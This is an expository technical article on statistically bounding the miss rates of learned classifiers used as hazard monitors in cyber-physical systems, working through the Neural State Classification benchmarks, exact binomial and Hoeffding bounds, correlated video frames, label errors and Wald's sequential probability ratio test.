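# Statistical certification of error rates in learned classifiers for safety-critical physical systems

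## Classifiers in physical systems and the errors they make

A cyber-physical system is a machine whose behaviour depends on both software and physics, such as a train with automatic braking, an aircraft on autopilot, a driverless car or a warehouse robot. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary entry *cyber physical systems* uses the definition from a 2019 international standard, a "system integrating computation with physical processes". Many of these machines now contain a learned classifier, a program that derives its rule from labelled examples instead of following one written by an engineer. These classifiers often judge whether the present situation is dangerous. Statistical certification means testing the classifier on a sample of situations and using the results to derive an upper limit on how often it errs.

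The classifier takes an input, which may be a camera image or a short list of measurements such as speed, angle and altitude, and computes a score, usually between 0 and 1. If the score reaches a fixed threshold, the system raises an alarm, which may apply the brakes, switch to a backup controller or alert a driver. Otherwise, the system continues operating as before.

An input is positive if the system ought to raise an alarm on it, because a hazard is present or the system could soon run into one. Every other input is negative. The classifier can make two kinds of error: a miss, or false negative, is a failure to raise an alarm on a positive input, and a false alarm, or false positive, is an alarm on a negative input. False alarms waste time and money, and operators who get too many of them learn to ignore the alarm. A miss is usually worse, because the machine continues towards the danger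 at full speed.

### Two ways to count a miss

Suppose testers draw 10,000 inputs, half of them positive. The classifier misses 20 of the 5,000 positives and raises a false alarm on 10 of the 5,000 negatives. Four measures describe the result.

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | probability that the label is right, over all inputs | 9,970 / 10,000 = 99.7% |
| Miss rate | probability of no alarm, given that the input is positive | 20 / 5,000 = 0.4% |
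| Joint miss probability | probability, over all inputs, that an input is positive and also missed | 20 / 10,000 = 0.2% |
| False alarm rate | probability of an alarm, given that the input is negative | 10 / 5,000 = 0.2% |

The miss rate is the 20 misses divided by the number of positive samples, and the joint miss probability is the same 20 misses divided by the number of all samples. The joint miss probability therefore equals the miss rate times the share of positives, here 0.4% × 0.5 = 0.2%. Both are called the "false-negative rate". In medicine and most of statistics, the phrase means the miss rate, but Phan, Paoletti and colleagues (2018) use it for the joint miss probability in *Neural State Classification for Hybrid Systems*. One of the levels they set out to certify was a false-negative rate of at most 0.2%. Half of their samples were positive, so a classifier could meet that level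 with a miss rate of 0.4%.

A factor of two matters little, but the factor grows as positives become rarer. In the 2017 precursor *How to Learn a Model Checker*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues tested several classifiers on a pendulum model, using a test set in which 12.5% of the states were positive. One small network had a false-negative rate of 0.2%, the same as before. That is 20 misses in 10,000 states, but only 1,250 of those states were positive, so the network missed 1.6% of the positives.

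If one input in a thousand is positive, which is still frequent for many hazards, the joint miss probability cannot exceed 0.1% however bad the classifier is. A requirement of "at most 0.2%" therefore rules out nothing. A classifier that never raised an alarm would pass with an accuracy of 99.9%, better than the 99.7% that Phan and colleagues also required. To keep the miss rate at 0.4% in this setting, the joint miss probability would have to be at most 0.0004%, or four in a million.

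If a test shows that the joint miss probability is at most ε, and the share of positives is π, then the miss rate is at most ε/π. If π is no larger than ε, this limit is at least 100% and therefore uninformative.

The joint miss probability measures how often, per input, the system misses a danger, and it is needed to calculate accidents per hour. The miss rate measures how often the system misses a danger when one is present, and it stays the same as positives become rarer or more common, provided that they remain the same kind of positives. A joint miss probability is nearly impossible to interpret without the share of positives.

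### Neural State Classification

Phan and colleagues' method, Neural State Classification (NSC), applies to hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with discrete modes. One example is their model of a car's cruise control, which has three continuous variables: the gap between the actual and the chosen speed, a running total that the controller uses to correct that gap, and a clock. The model also has six modes. In one, the controller steers the speed gap towards zero; in another, the car accelerates steadily; and the other four make up two levels of braking. Eleven transitions connect the modes, and some states have more than one possible future.

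NSC is used to decide whether such a system, starting from a given state, can reach an unsafe state within a given time. In the cruise-control model, a state is unsafe if the car is travelling at least 1 metre per second below the reference speed, and the time bound is 10. A state is positive if at least one possible course of events leads from it to an unsafe state within the bound. Usually, nothing has gone wrong yet in a positive state. States that are already unsafe are trivially positive, and Phan and colleagues left them out of the samples.

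This question is undecidable for hybrid systems, except for some restricted classes. The available tools therefore approximate the answer, and they may be too slow to use while a machine is moving. NSC does the slow computation in advance, using a reliable procedure to label many sampled states and then training a neural network on the labels. Only the network runs on board the machine, and it classifies any state in about a millisecond. The networks were tiny even for 2018, with three hidden layers of ten neurons each.

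The labelling procedure is called the oracle, and every error rate is measured against its labels. For deterministic systems, where each state has exactly one future, Phan and colleagues ran a numerical simulation and checked whether it entered the unsafe region. For the other systems they used dReal, a solver that can prove that a set of equations and inequalities has no solution. They first tried to prove that no path leads from the state to the unsafe region, and labelled the state negative if the proof succeeded. If it failed, they tried to prove that such a path exists, and labelled the state positive if that succeeded. Both attempts can fail, because dReal works only up to a chosen numerical precision. Phan and colleagues planned to label such a state positive as a precaution, but none occurred.

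When dangerous states are rare, uniform sampling yields few positive examples to learn from. Phan and colleagues addressed this by simulating the system in reverse from randomly chosen unsafe states and collecting the states that could have led to them. They used these to build datasets that were half positive and half negative.

The evaluation covered six benchmark models. The training set usually contained 20,000 states, and the test set contained 10,000 new ones. The figures below are for one type of network, on uniformly sampled states.

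| Model | Unsafe outcome | Time bound | Training states | Accuracy | Joint miss probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking neuron | voltage drops below its resting range | 20 | 20,000 | 99.81% | 0.10% |
| Inverted pendulum | leans more than 45° from vertical | 5 | 20,000 | 99.98% | 0% |
| Quadcopter | hits the ground | 15 | 20,000 | 99.83% | 0.10% |
| Cruise control | speed 1 m/s or more below reference | 10 | 20,000 | 99.95% | 0.01% |
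| Powertrain | air-fuel ratio more than 50% off target | 1 | 20,000 | 96.68% | 1.28% |
| Powertrain | same | 1 | 1,000,000 | 99.25% | 0.33% |
| Helicopter | hits the ground | 5 | 20,000 | 98.49% | 0.84% |
| Helicopter | same | 5 | 1,000,000 | 99.92% | 0.04% |

In the main 2018 results, the best classifier for each of the six models had an accuracy between 99.25% and 99.98% and a false-negative rate between zero and 0.33%. These ranges include two harder models, a helicopter with 29 variables and a powertrain with strongly nonlinear dynamics, whose classifiers were trained on a million states. With the usual 20,000 states, neither came near the results for the other four. A crude method that copies the label of the nearest training state also did worse on these two, scoring about 70% compared with above 99% on the pendulum.

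Phan and colleagues do not report the share of positives with these figures, so the powertrain's 0.33% cannot be converted into a miss rate. The miss rate is at least 0.33% and could be several times that. The pendulum's zero means there were no misses among 10,000 sampled states, and their 99% confidence interval for it extends to 0.06%. After certifying some of the classifiers with sequential tests, they reduced the misses further by lowering the threshold and retraining on missed states, which brought the range down to 0–0.15%.

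The 2017 precursor covered the neuron, the pendulum and the quadcopter, with best accuracies of 99.82% to 100% and false-negative rates from 0.07% down to 0. The two papers report the same accuracies for the neuron and the quadcopter, but with the false-negative and false-positive columns exchanged. A support vector machine, one of the weaker methods, has 1.98% false negatives on the quadcopter in 2017 and 0.69% in 2018, at the same accuracy of 97.33%. For the neural networks, the exchange changes the figures by at most about a tenth of a percentage point, so the main claims still hold.

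This line of research continued under the name Neural Predictive Monitoring. *Neural Predictive Monitoring under Partial Observability* (2021) drops the assumption that the classifier sees the full state. Its classifier works from a sequence of past observations, as a real machine with imperfect sensors would have to. The paper also calls false negatives "the most problematic errors from a safety-critical viewpoint". *Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios* (2025) lists half a dozen papers in the same framework and extends the approach to systems whose behaviour is random.

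### A statistical guarantee compared with a formal proof

The pendulum in the NSC benchmarks is deterministic. From a given state it either can or cannot fall past 45° within the time limit, and the network assigns that state the same label on every run. Only the choice of state is random, so a miss rate of 0.4% is a frequency over an input distribution, which describes how often each input occurs. The same classifier can have a different miss rate on a different distribution.

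In the 2017 experiments, Phan and colleagues divided the state spaces of the pendulum and the neuron into a grid of 20 by 20 cells and tested the network on 10,000 states from each cell. In most cells it made no errors. The errors were along the border between the positive and negative regions, where a small change in state determines whether the system ends up in danger. In the worst cells, the lower bound of the 99% confidence interval for accuracy was 96.97% for the pendulum and 95.92% for the neuron, although the pendulum network was 99.99% accurate over the whole space. If a machine often operates near that border, its network will have a much higher error rate than the average over the whole space.

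The test adds a second kind of chance, because a finite sample may happen to contain few of the inputs that the classifier gets wrong. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak, 2026) describes probably approximately correct guarantees as having "two layers of probability", one for accuracy and one for confidence. In the paper's form, the probability, over the random draw of the test sample, that the true error rate exceeds a limit ε is at most β, and the confidence level is 1 − β.

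An upper bound of 0.2% on the joint miss probability at 99% confidence can still be below the true probability. If a hundred laboratories each drew their own test sample and applied the same procedure, on average at most one would publish a bound that is too low, and nobody could identify that laboratory from its published figure. The guarantee applies to the procedure and to a long run of inputs from the tested distribution, not to any particular input.

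*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) defines formal verification as deciding whether a property of a network's output holds for every input in a specified region. In practice, a verifier searches for a counterexample. If it shows that none exists, the property holds throughout the region, including for inputs that no tester would have thought to sample. Researchers most often study local robustness, which means that every input within a small distance of a given correctly classified input gets the same label.

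Proving everything about a classifier is impractical partly because of the computation required. For networks built from the common ReLU unit, which passes positive numbers on and replaces negative ones with zero, verification is NP-complete, so the worst case is likely to take time exponential in the size of the network. Memory is also a constraint. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculate that the weights of a single layer with 262,144 neurons and 4,096 inputs take about 4 gigabytes, not counting the memory the verifier itself needs. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, put the practical limit at a few thousand neurons. That now looks too low, since Vorobyov and Ilyushin report a complete proof for one property of a large image classifier. Still, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), who organise the field's annual competition, call neural network verification an open problem in *The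 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. One of the competing tools, NNV, now includes a sampling-based method that handles large networks better but gives only probabilistic guarantees.

For NSC, though, deciding what to prove is harder than computing the proof, since any modern verifier can handle a network with thirty hidden neurons. Local robustness shows only that a label does not change near a given point, so a classifier that calls an entire dangerous region safe is still perfectly robust inside it. Proving that there are no misses requires a mathematical description of the positive inputs to compare the network with. In NSC, these inputs are the states from which danger is reachable, and whether a state belongs to that set is undecidable in general. The problem is harder still for camera images, because nobody has a formula for which images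 show a person on the track.

When the physics is fully known, a solver can bound a network's error across the whole domain. In *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025) train a network to approximate a value function, which assigns to each state and time a number that is zero or negative exactly when the system can enter the target region, here the unsafe one. The true function satisfies a known differential equation, so dReal, the solver that labels states one at a time in NSC, can search the domain for a point where the network violates the equation by more than a set tolerance. If it finds one, the network is trained further on states near that point. If it proves none exists, the network's output is within a known distance ε of the true value everywhere in the domain. Raising an alarm wherever the output is at most ε then catches every state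 in the domain from which the system can enter the unsafe region, but also causes false alarms in a band along the border of that set.

Their worked example is a simple body with a position and a velocity under one control input. Yang, Hu and Wei (2024), in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, obtained verified networks of a related kind for nine common control tasks. Both sets of proofs are about the equations, so they apply to the actual machine only as far as the equations describe it.

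Statistical testing needs only a source of inputs and an oracle to label them, and it works on a classifier whose internals the tester cannot see. Levy and Perl say this is why research has moved towards it. They also cite a comparison on aircraft collision-avoidance networks of 300 neurons, small enough for an exact count of errors under small disturbances. The statistical estimates came within 1% of the exact values and took under 16 minutes, while the exact count took hours. If that 1% means percentage points, it is larger than every headline miss figure in NSC, so the comparison is better evidence of the method's speed than of its accuracy at very small error rates.

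The main drawback, as Levy and Perl acknowledge, is that the result depends on how the testers sampled. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), from a meeting funded by the US National Science Foundation, similarly objects that these methods assume an input distribution that may not hold in practice. It adds that conventional verification of the surrounding software typically assumes each component is correct, so engineers who have to certify a whole machine have no obvious way to account for a component that is correct 99.8% of the time.

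## Bounding an error rate from a fixed test set

Suppose a tester draws n positive inputs independently from the distribution on which the classifier will work, and the classifier misses k of them. The ratio k/n estimates the miss rate, but the true rate may be higher if the tester was lucky. The upper bound on the true rate depends on n, k and the confidence level.

### From misses to an upper bound

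Start with no misses at all. If the true miss rate is p, the classifier catches one positive with probability 1 − p, and all n of them with probability (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the less likely a clean result becomes. The tester chooses a small probability δ, often 5%, and rules out every p at which a clean result would be less likely than δ. To certify a miss rate of at most p, the tester therefore needs enough positives that

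(1 − p)^n ≤ δ, which means n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p).

To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most 0.1%, the test needs 2,995 positives without a miss, because ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 is 2,994.2.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, and ln 0.05 is very close to −3, so the 95% upper bound after n positives without a miss is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Three hundred positives without a miss support a limit of 1%, and 3,000 support a limit of 0.1%. At 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, so reducing the risk of a false certificate from 5% to 1% takes about 50% more samples for the same limit.

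If the classifier does miss some positives, the same reasoning applies to the probability of seeing k misses or fewer. The Clopper-Pearson bound, which dates from 1934, is the largest p for which

Σ C(n, i) p^i (1 − p)^(n−i) ≥ δ, with i running from 0 to k.

Each term is the probability of exactly i misses. In a spreadsheet, BETA.INV(1 − δ, k + 1, n − k) returns the upper bound. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) points out that this calculation finds the exact worst case, so no tighter bound is possible. A classifier that misses 20 of 5,000 positives has an observed miss rate of 0.40% and an upper bound of 0.58% at 95% confidence.

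Phan and colleagues used two-sided 99% Clopper-Pearson intervals, which leave a 0.5% risk that the upper end falls below the true rate. For the pendulum, with zero misses in 10,000 states, the upper end is 5.3/10,000, or 0.053%, which they rounded up to 0.06%. This is an upper limit on the joint probability that a state is positive and the network misses it. With no misses on their balanced test set, where only half the states were positive, the limit on the miss rate among positive states is twice as high, about 0.11%.

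The next table gives the number of positives a tester needs at 95% confidence. The last column converts the 0.1% requirement into total images, assuming one image in a thousand is positive.

| Misses in the test | Positives for a 1% limit | Positives for a 0.1% limit | Positives for a 0.01% limit | Total images for a 0.1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 473 | 4,742 | 47,437 | 4.7 million |
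| 2 | 628 | 6,294 | 62,956 | 6.3 million |
| 5 | 1,049 | 10,511 | 105,128 | 10.5 million |

A larger test that allows some misses can be a better choice than the smallest test, because a good classifier is more likely to pass it. A classifier with a true miss rate of 0.05%, half the permitted 0.1%, has a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 positives without a miss, but a 57% chance of passing the larger test that allows five misses. The tester has to fix the size in advance. Planning for 2,995 positives, seeing one miss and then continuing to 4,742 raises the risk of a false certificate from 5% to about 7.6%. Tests that can stop or continue depending on the results need different formulas.

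Only positives count towards the requirement. If one input in eight is positive, getting 2,995 positives takes about 24,000 inputs. If one in a thousand is positive, it takes about three million, and a careful tester would collect 3.1 million because the number of positives in a random sample varies. Testers can instead stage dangerous scenes or generate dangerous states by simulating backwards from accidents, as Phan and colleagues did. The bound then holds for the staged or generated positives, which may be easier or harder to classify than those the system will encounter in use. Simply counting errors becomes impractical for limits far below 0.01%.

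### Why Hoeffding's inequality needs far more data

Papers on machine learning often use a simpler formula. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that an observed rate falls short of the true rate by ε or more, and it gives

n ≥ ln(1/δ) / (2ε²).

A two-sided version, which also covers errors in the other direction, has 2/δ in place of 1/δ. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) uses this version to calculate that a test set needs 185 examples for a margin of 10 percentage points at 95% confidence, and 26,492 for a margin of one point at 99%.

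Certifying a miss rate of 0.1% after a test without misses means setting the margin to 0.1 percentage points. The one-sided formula then requires about 1.5 million positives, compared with 2,995 for the exact calculation.

| Certified miss rate | Positives needed, exact | Positives needed, Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 150 |
| 1% | 299 | 14,979 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,497,867 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | about 150 million |

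The ratio between the two is roughly 1/(2ε), so it grows tenfold each time the limit shrinks tenfold. Hoeffding's inequality holds for any true rate, so its margin must be wide enough for a rate of 50%, where the number of errors varies most. The variance per input is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% but only about 0.001 at 0.1%. A bound that uses the smaller variance needs a much smaller test set. *Probabilistic Verification of Black-Box Systems* (Blohm, 2025) uses a Chernoff bound, a relative of Hoeffding's inequality in which the margin is a fraction of the expected count. For a test without misses, it gives n ≥ 2 ln(1/δ)/p, or 5,992 positives for a limit of 0.1%, which is only twice the exact number.

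The choice of formula matters for many real requirements. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) analyses an airport-sign detector that is allowed at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ failures to confirm a sign per taxi operation. A direct test needs 14,978 independent taxi operations past such a sign without a failure if the bound is computed with the exact formula, and 37 million if it is computed with Hoeffding's inequality. Hoeffding's inequality is still useful for averages of quantities that are not simple counts and for rates near 50%, but there is no good reason to use it for misses, since a spreadsheet computes the exact bound just as quickly.

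### Bounds from training data

A test set takes labelled examples away from training. Statistical learning theory can instead bound the error rate using only the training data, by adding a penalty for complexity to the training error. The penalty is necessary because training picks, from a vast number of possible classifiers, one that happens to fit these particular examples. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) derives the simplest version by applying Hoeffding's inequality to every classifier in a finite class and adding up the probabilities that the bound fails. With M classifiers, the ln(1/δ) term in the bound becomes ln(M/δ).

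A neural network has continuous weights, so M is infinite. The theory then replaces it with the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. In a proof about retraining, Phan and colleagues use a formula of this kind by Vladimir Vapnik, one of the founders of the theory. With m training samples and VC dimension D, the penalty is

√( (D(ln(2m/D) + 1) − ln(η/4)) / m ),

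and the bound holds except with probability η.

Phan and colleagues' pendulum network has two inputs and 261 weights and biases. If its VC dimension is also 261, which is probably an underestimate, the penalty at 95% confidence with 20,000 training states is 28 percentage points. By comparison, the network got 0.02% of its test states wrong. Reducing the penalty to 0.2 points would take about 1.1 billion training states. Phan and colleagues call such bounds "very conservative and thus of little use in practice" and certify their networks with fresh samples instead.

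The problem is worse for larger networks, which often have many more weights than training examples. The calculated limit on the error then exceeds the largest possible error, and *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) calls such a bound vacuous. Bazinet and colleagues give the example of a handwritten-digit classifier whose error bound, based on the size of the weights, is 314 million per cent.

They also get around the problem by training a second, simpler classifier, the surrogate, for which learning theory does give a meaningful bound. Then they run both classifiers on unlabeled inputs, count how often the two disagree, and apply the exact binomial bound to this count to bound the disagreement rate. The original classifier can be wrong only where the surrogate is wrong or where the two disagree, so its error rate is at most the sum of the two bounds.

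On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the original network had a test error of 0.5%, and four of their five variants certified error limits between 1.8% and 4.8% at 99% confidence. On CIFAR10, a set of small photographs, the test error was 5.8%, and the same variants certified limits between 17% and 57%. These are real guarantees for unmodified networks, which earlier methods rarely achieved, but they are far from 0.1%. A plain test gives a tighter bound. If the network made 50 errors on 10,000 new digits, the same 0.5%, the upper bound would be about 0.7%. Even the best of the four variants relies on testing, because it trains the surrogate on a random part of the data and uses the rest to bound the surrogate's error. The approach makes most sense where unlabelled inputs are plentiful and labels are expensive.

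Blohm applies the VC dimension more usefully, to a small class of candidate safety specifications instead of the network. The required sample size then depends on the complexity of that class, not on the size of the network. A single sample also covers every specification in the class, so the tester can choose among them afterwards without collecting new data.

### Frames from the same video

The exact bound assumes independent inputs, but consecutive video frames are not independent. *Sampling Strategies for Efficient Training of Deep Learning Object Detection Algorithms* (2025) describes successive frames of a 30-hertz recording as "highly correlated and redundant". A classifier that misses a person in one frame will probably miss the same person in the next.

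Survey statisticians have long had a measure for this, the design effect. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (2026) applies it to classifiers tested on several texts by the same person. For clusters of B observations each, it is approximately

1 + ρ(B − 1),

where ρ is the share of the total variance that lies between clusters. If all observations in a cluster behave identically, ρ is 1. Dividing the number of observations by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

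Suppose a classifier misses none of 3,000 positive frames drawn from 100 separate one-second clips. Treating every frame as independent gives an upper limit of 0.1% on the miss rate. If the correlation ρ between frames in the same clip is 0.5, the design effect is 15.5, the effective sample size is about 194, and the limit rises to roughly 1.5%. If ρ is 1, there are only 100 independent observations, and the limit is 3%. A tester who has seen no misses cannot estimate ρ from the results, because they are all the same, so it is prudent to assume that ρ is 1 and count clips instead of frames.

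Some recent evaluations already use whole recordings, rather than frames, as the unit of analysis. Farooq et al. (2026), in *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics*, do so for their main comparisons because neighbouring frames would artificially inflate the sample size. They also note that their data contain far fewer unsafe events than frames. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) calculates its confidence intervals from 10,000 random resamples of whole videos, drawn with replacement. This works well for an average score, but it fails for a test without misses, because every resample would also contain no misses and the interval would shrink to a single point at zero.

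Counting encounters instead of frames makes a test take much longer. At 30 frames a second, three million images are only 28 hours of video. If a machine meets one hazard an hour, 2,995 separate encounters take four months of continuous operation.

### One test set and several classifiers

Suppose a developer tests six classifiers on the same 2,995 positives and keeps one that has no misses. If all six have a true miss rate just above 0.1%, each has nearly a 5% chance of passing by luck, and the chance that at least one passes can approach 30%. The procedure may therefore provide little more than 70% confidence, rather than the 95% stated on the certificate.

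The Bonferroni correction fixes this by dividing the permitted risk δ equally among the m candidates. Each must pass at a risk of δ/m, which requires about ln(m/δ)/p positives if the test has no misses. Because m appears inside a logarithm, this number grows slowly as candidates are added. A limit of 0.1% requires 4,786 positives for six candidates, 7,598 for a hundred, and 9,899 for a thousand. Farooq et al. use Holm's method, a refinement that keeps the same overall risk but relaxes the requirement step by step after the clearest results.

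The correction can have little effect, as it does on the headline figures for NSC. Phan and colleagues compared six types of classifier and reported the best result for each model, without adjusting the intervals for this selection. For the pendulum, dividing the risk by six raises the upper limit from 0.053% to 0.071%.

Repeated development on the same test set is more dangerous, because each new classifier depends on how the previous ones did. A Bonferroni correction is still workable if the developer learns only whether each classifier passed or failed. After t verdicts there are 2^t possible histories, so ten rounds of testing could involve at most 1,023 classifiers, and correcting for all of them requires 9,922 positives. If the developer looks at the individual misses and retrains on them, there are far too many possible histories for any useful correction. The only remedy is a fresh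 test set, kept from the developers until they have chosen the final classifier.

### Wrong labels

More data cannot compensate for wrong labels. Suppose that 0.2% of the inputs marked positive are actually negative. A perfect classifier would raise no alarm on them, and the tester would count each one as a miss. Among 3,000 inputs marked positive, about six would be mislabeled, and the chance of recording no misses would be 0.25%. As the sample grows, the observed miss rate approaches 0.2%, so no test with these labels can reliably certify a miss rate of 0.1%, even for a perfect classifier. Well-known datasets have more label errors than this. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) estimated that between 1.4% and 3.9% of objects had the wrong class label in each of four widely used sets of photographs and street scenes.

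A tester can fix much of this by having people re-examine every apparent miss. Positives that the annotators overlooked are harder to catch because they are labeled negative. If the classifier also misses one, its answer matches the label and nobody re-examines it. If annotators overlooked a share u of the true positives, and the miss rate on the rest is at most p, the true miss rate can be as high as (1 − u)p + u.

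Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025), in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, measured how often this happens with pedestrians in KITTI, a driving dataset from 2012. They had several people search each of 1,497 images, then collected at least 22 answers on each candidate. The original labels contained 896 pedestrians. Under the strictest criteria, which excluded small figures, doubtful cases and regions that the original annotators had deliberately left out, they found another 42 with no label. That makes u about 4.5%, so a test on the original labels that seemed to certify a miss rate of 0.1% would support a limit no lower than 4.6%. Their headline figure of at least 18% label errors also counts smaller pedestrians and badly placed boxes.

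The 2026 study covers all kinds of objects. Expert reviewers found that the original labels left out 41.5% of visible objects in KITTI and 11.1% in Cityscapes, another driving dataset. The KITTI figure is high partly because it counts regions that annotators left out on purpose. New labels from a process with at least eleven annotators per object still missed 11.6% in KITTI and 3.8% in Cityscapes.

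A detector trained on incomplete labels can learn to miss the same objects, which makes the formula's worst case more plausible. On KITTI, the detector RT-DETR scored 78.5 on average precision, a standard measure of detection quality, against the original labels and 27.3 against the new ones. Grounding DINO, a general-purpose detector not specifically trained on KITTI, improved from 29.2 to 39.4, probably because some detections counted as false alarms under the original labels were real objects.

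To certify an error rate of 0.1% with fallible labels, a tester has to test the labels as well. One way is to allow 0.05% for the classifier's misses and 0.05% for positives the annotators overlooked, each at 97.5% confidence, which bounds the total at 0.1% with 95% confidence. The classifier must then detect all of 7,376 labelled positives, and the annotators must have overlooked none of another 7,376 positives found independently of them.

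## Testing in sequence until the evidence suffices

A few dozen positives are enough to show that a classifier misses one in ten, but a tester who has committed to a test set of 10,000 has to label them all. Stopping early saves a lot of work when every label takes a solver run or a physical trial. However, the bounds for a fixed test set, including the Clopper-Pearson bound, fail if the tester uses the results to decide when to stop.

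### Why repeated looks inflate the error

Extending a test of 2,995 positives once, after a single miss, raises the risk of a false certificate from 5% to about 7.6%. The risk grows further if the tester recalculates the 95% upper bound after every positive and stops as soon as the bound drops to 0.1%, because a bad classifier then has many more chances to pass by luck. By 10,511 positives, the risk is about 13%.

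In *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) proved that if a tester recomputes a standard confidence interval indefinitely, after every sample, then for some true rates the interval is certain to exclude the true rate at some point. They found that most earlier work on learning the unknown probabilities of a random system had made this mistake, which invalidates its correctness proofs.

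The mistake is also common in software for statistical model checking, which runs many random simulations of a system to estimate how likely some behaviour is. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) surveyed the default methods of these tools. Ten could sample until the estimate was precise enough, but only two of them used a method that provably keeps its stated confidence. One of the other eight recomputed the Clopper-Pearson interval as it sampled. That interval is narrowest when the sample happens to contain few errors, so the tool tends to stop at those points.

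Robotics researchers face the same temptation because they can often run only 10 to 60 trials. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, point out that adding trials to an inconclusive fixed-size test and rerunning it is a form of p-hacking.

### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

The statistician Abraham Wald solved this problem during the Second World War with the sequential probability ratio test, or SPRT. The tester chooses two error rates in advance: p₀, which is too high to accept, and a lower rate p₁, which is clearly good enough. The test then decides between two hypotheses:

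- H₀: the true rate is p₀ or higher.
- H₁: the true rate is p₁ or lower.

After m samples with k misses, the tester computes the likelihood ratio

Λ = [p₁^k (1 − p₁)^(m−k)] / [p₀^k (1 − p₀)^(m−k)],

which is how many times more probable these results are at rate p₁ than at rate p₀. Every sample without a miss raises Λ slightly, and every miss lowers it sharply. The tester passes the classifier once Λ reaches A = (1 − β)/α, fails it once Λ drops to B = β/(1 − α), and otherwise draws another sample. Here α is the accepted risk of passing a classifier whose rate is p₀ or higher, and β is the accepted risk of failing one whose rate is p₁ or lower.

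The tester can check Λ after every sample without inflating the risk of a false pass. Any sequence of results that ends in a pass is at least A times as probable at rate p₁ as at rate p₀. At rate p₁ the probabilities of all these sequences add up to at most 1, so at rate p₀ they add up to at most 1/A, however long the test runs. With α = β = 0.01, A is 99 and the risk of a false pass is at most about 1.01%, slightly above the nominal 1%.

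The rates between p₁ and p₀ form the indifference region. Legay, Delahaye and Bensalem explain in *Statistical Model Checking* (2010) that a tester who uses such a region accepts either verdict for rates inside it, because those rates are close enough to the requirement. Some gap is unavoidable, since no test of practical size can tell a rate of 0.2000% from one of 0.2001%. Budde and colleagues accept the SPRT as sound if users count this region as part of the permitted error.

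In his doctoral thesis, Håkan Younes turned Wald's test into an algorithm for statistical model checking, which determines whether a system that behaves randomly meets a requirement often enough. *Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties* (2026) still describes Wald's test as the traditional choice for this. Phan and colleagues used the same test to determine whether a classifier labels randomly chosen states correctly often enough.

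### How Phan and colleagues certified their networks

Phan and colleagues required a joint miss probability of at most 0.2%. They set δ, their symbol for half the width of the indifference region, to 0.001, so p₀ was 0.3% and p₁ was 0.1%. Both α and β were 0.01.

If the network makes no misses, Λ is (0.999/0.997)^m, and the network passes when this reaches 99. Equivalently, (0.997/0.999)^m has to fall below 0.01/0.99. This takes

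m = ln 99 / ln(0.999/0.997) ≈ 2,293 samples,

which matches the 2,300 in their results. A miss divides Λ by three, and making up for it takes about 550 more samples. A network with one miss can therefore pass after 2,843 samples, one with two misses after 3,392, and one with three after 3,941. The published table contains 2,900, 3,400 and 4,000, as one would expect if they checked Λ after every hundred states. A quick failure takes at least five misses, all within the first 453 samples.

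They ran 48 tests, covering six types of classifier on four models. Each classifier had to meet the limit on misses and, separately, an accuracy of at least 99.7%. They left out the helicopter and powertrain models, which need far more training data. The verdicts on misses are below, with the number of samples each test used.

| Classifier | Neuron | Pendulum | Quadcopter | Cruise control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
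| Deep network, sigmoid units | pass, 2,900 | pass, 2,300 | pass, 2,300 | pass, 2,300 |
| Deep network, ReLU units | fail, 8,600 | pass, 4,000 | pass, 7,300 | pass, 2,300 |
| Shallow network | fail, 1,000 | pass, 2,300 | pass, 3,400 | pass, 2,300 |
| Support vector machine | fail, 600 | pass, 2,300 | fail, 5,300 | pass, 2,300 |
| Decision tree | fail, 3,300 | pass, 15,000 | fail, 1,100 | pass, 2,900 |
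| Nearest neighbour | fail, 300 | pass, 2,900 | fail, 1,300 | fail, 2,300 |

Only the sigmoid deep network passed all eight of its tests. The accuracy requirement was harder to meet, and the classifiers passed 7 of the 24 accuracy tests, compared with 15 of the 24 tests for misses. Only 3 of the 48 tests, all on the pendulum, needed more than 10,000 samples, and the longest needed 28,500.

The entry that has the nearest-neighbour method failing on cruise control after 2,300 samples looks doubtful and may be a misprint. Failing at that point would require at least nine misses, but Phan and colleagues' separate test on 10,000 states found just 11, a rate of 0.11%.

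### What a pass means

A classifier with a joint miss probability of 0.3% or more would have passed at most about 1% of the time. The test gives no such assurance for rates between 0.1% and 0.3%, although half of that range exceeds the stated requirement of 0.2%. Wald's approximations for these settings show how the test behaves in that range.

| True joint miss probability | Chance of passing | Average number of samples |
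|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 2,293 |
| 0.10% | at least 99% | about 5,000 |
| 0.15% | about 85% | about 9,000 |
| 0.20% | about a third | about 10,000 |
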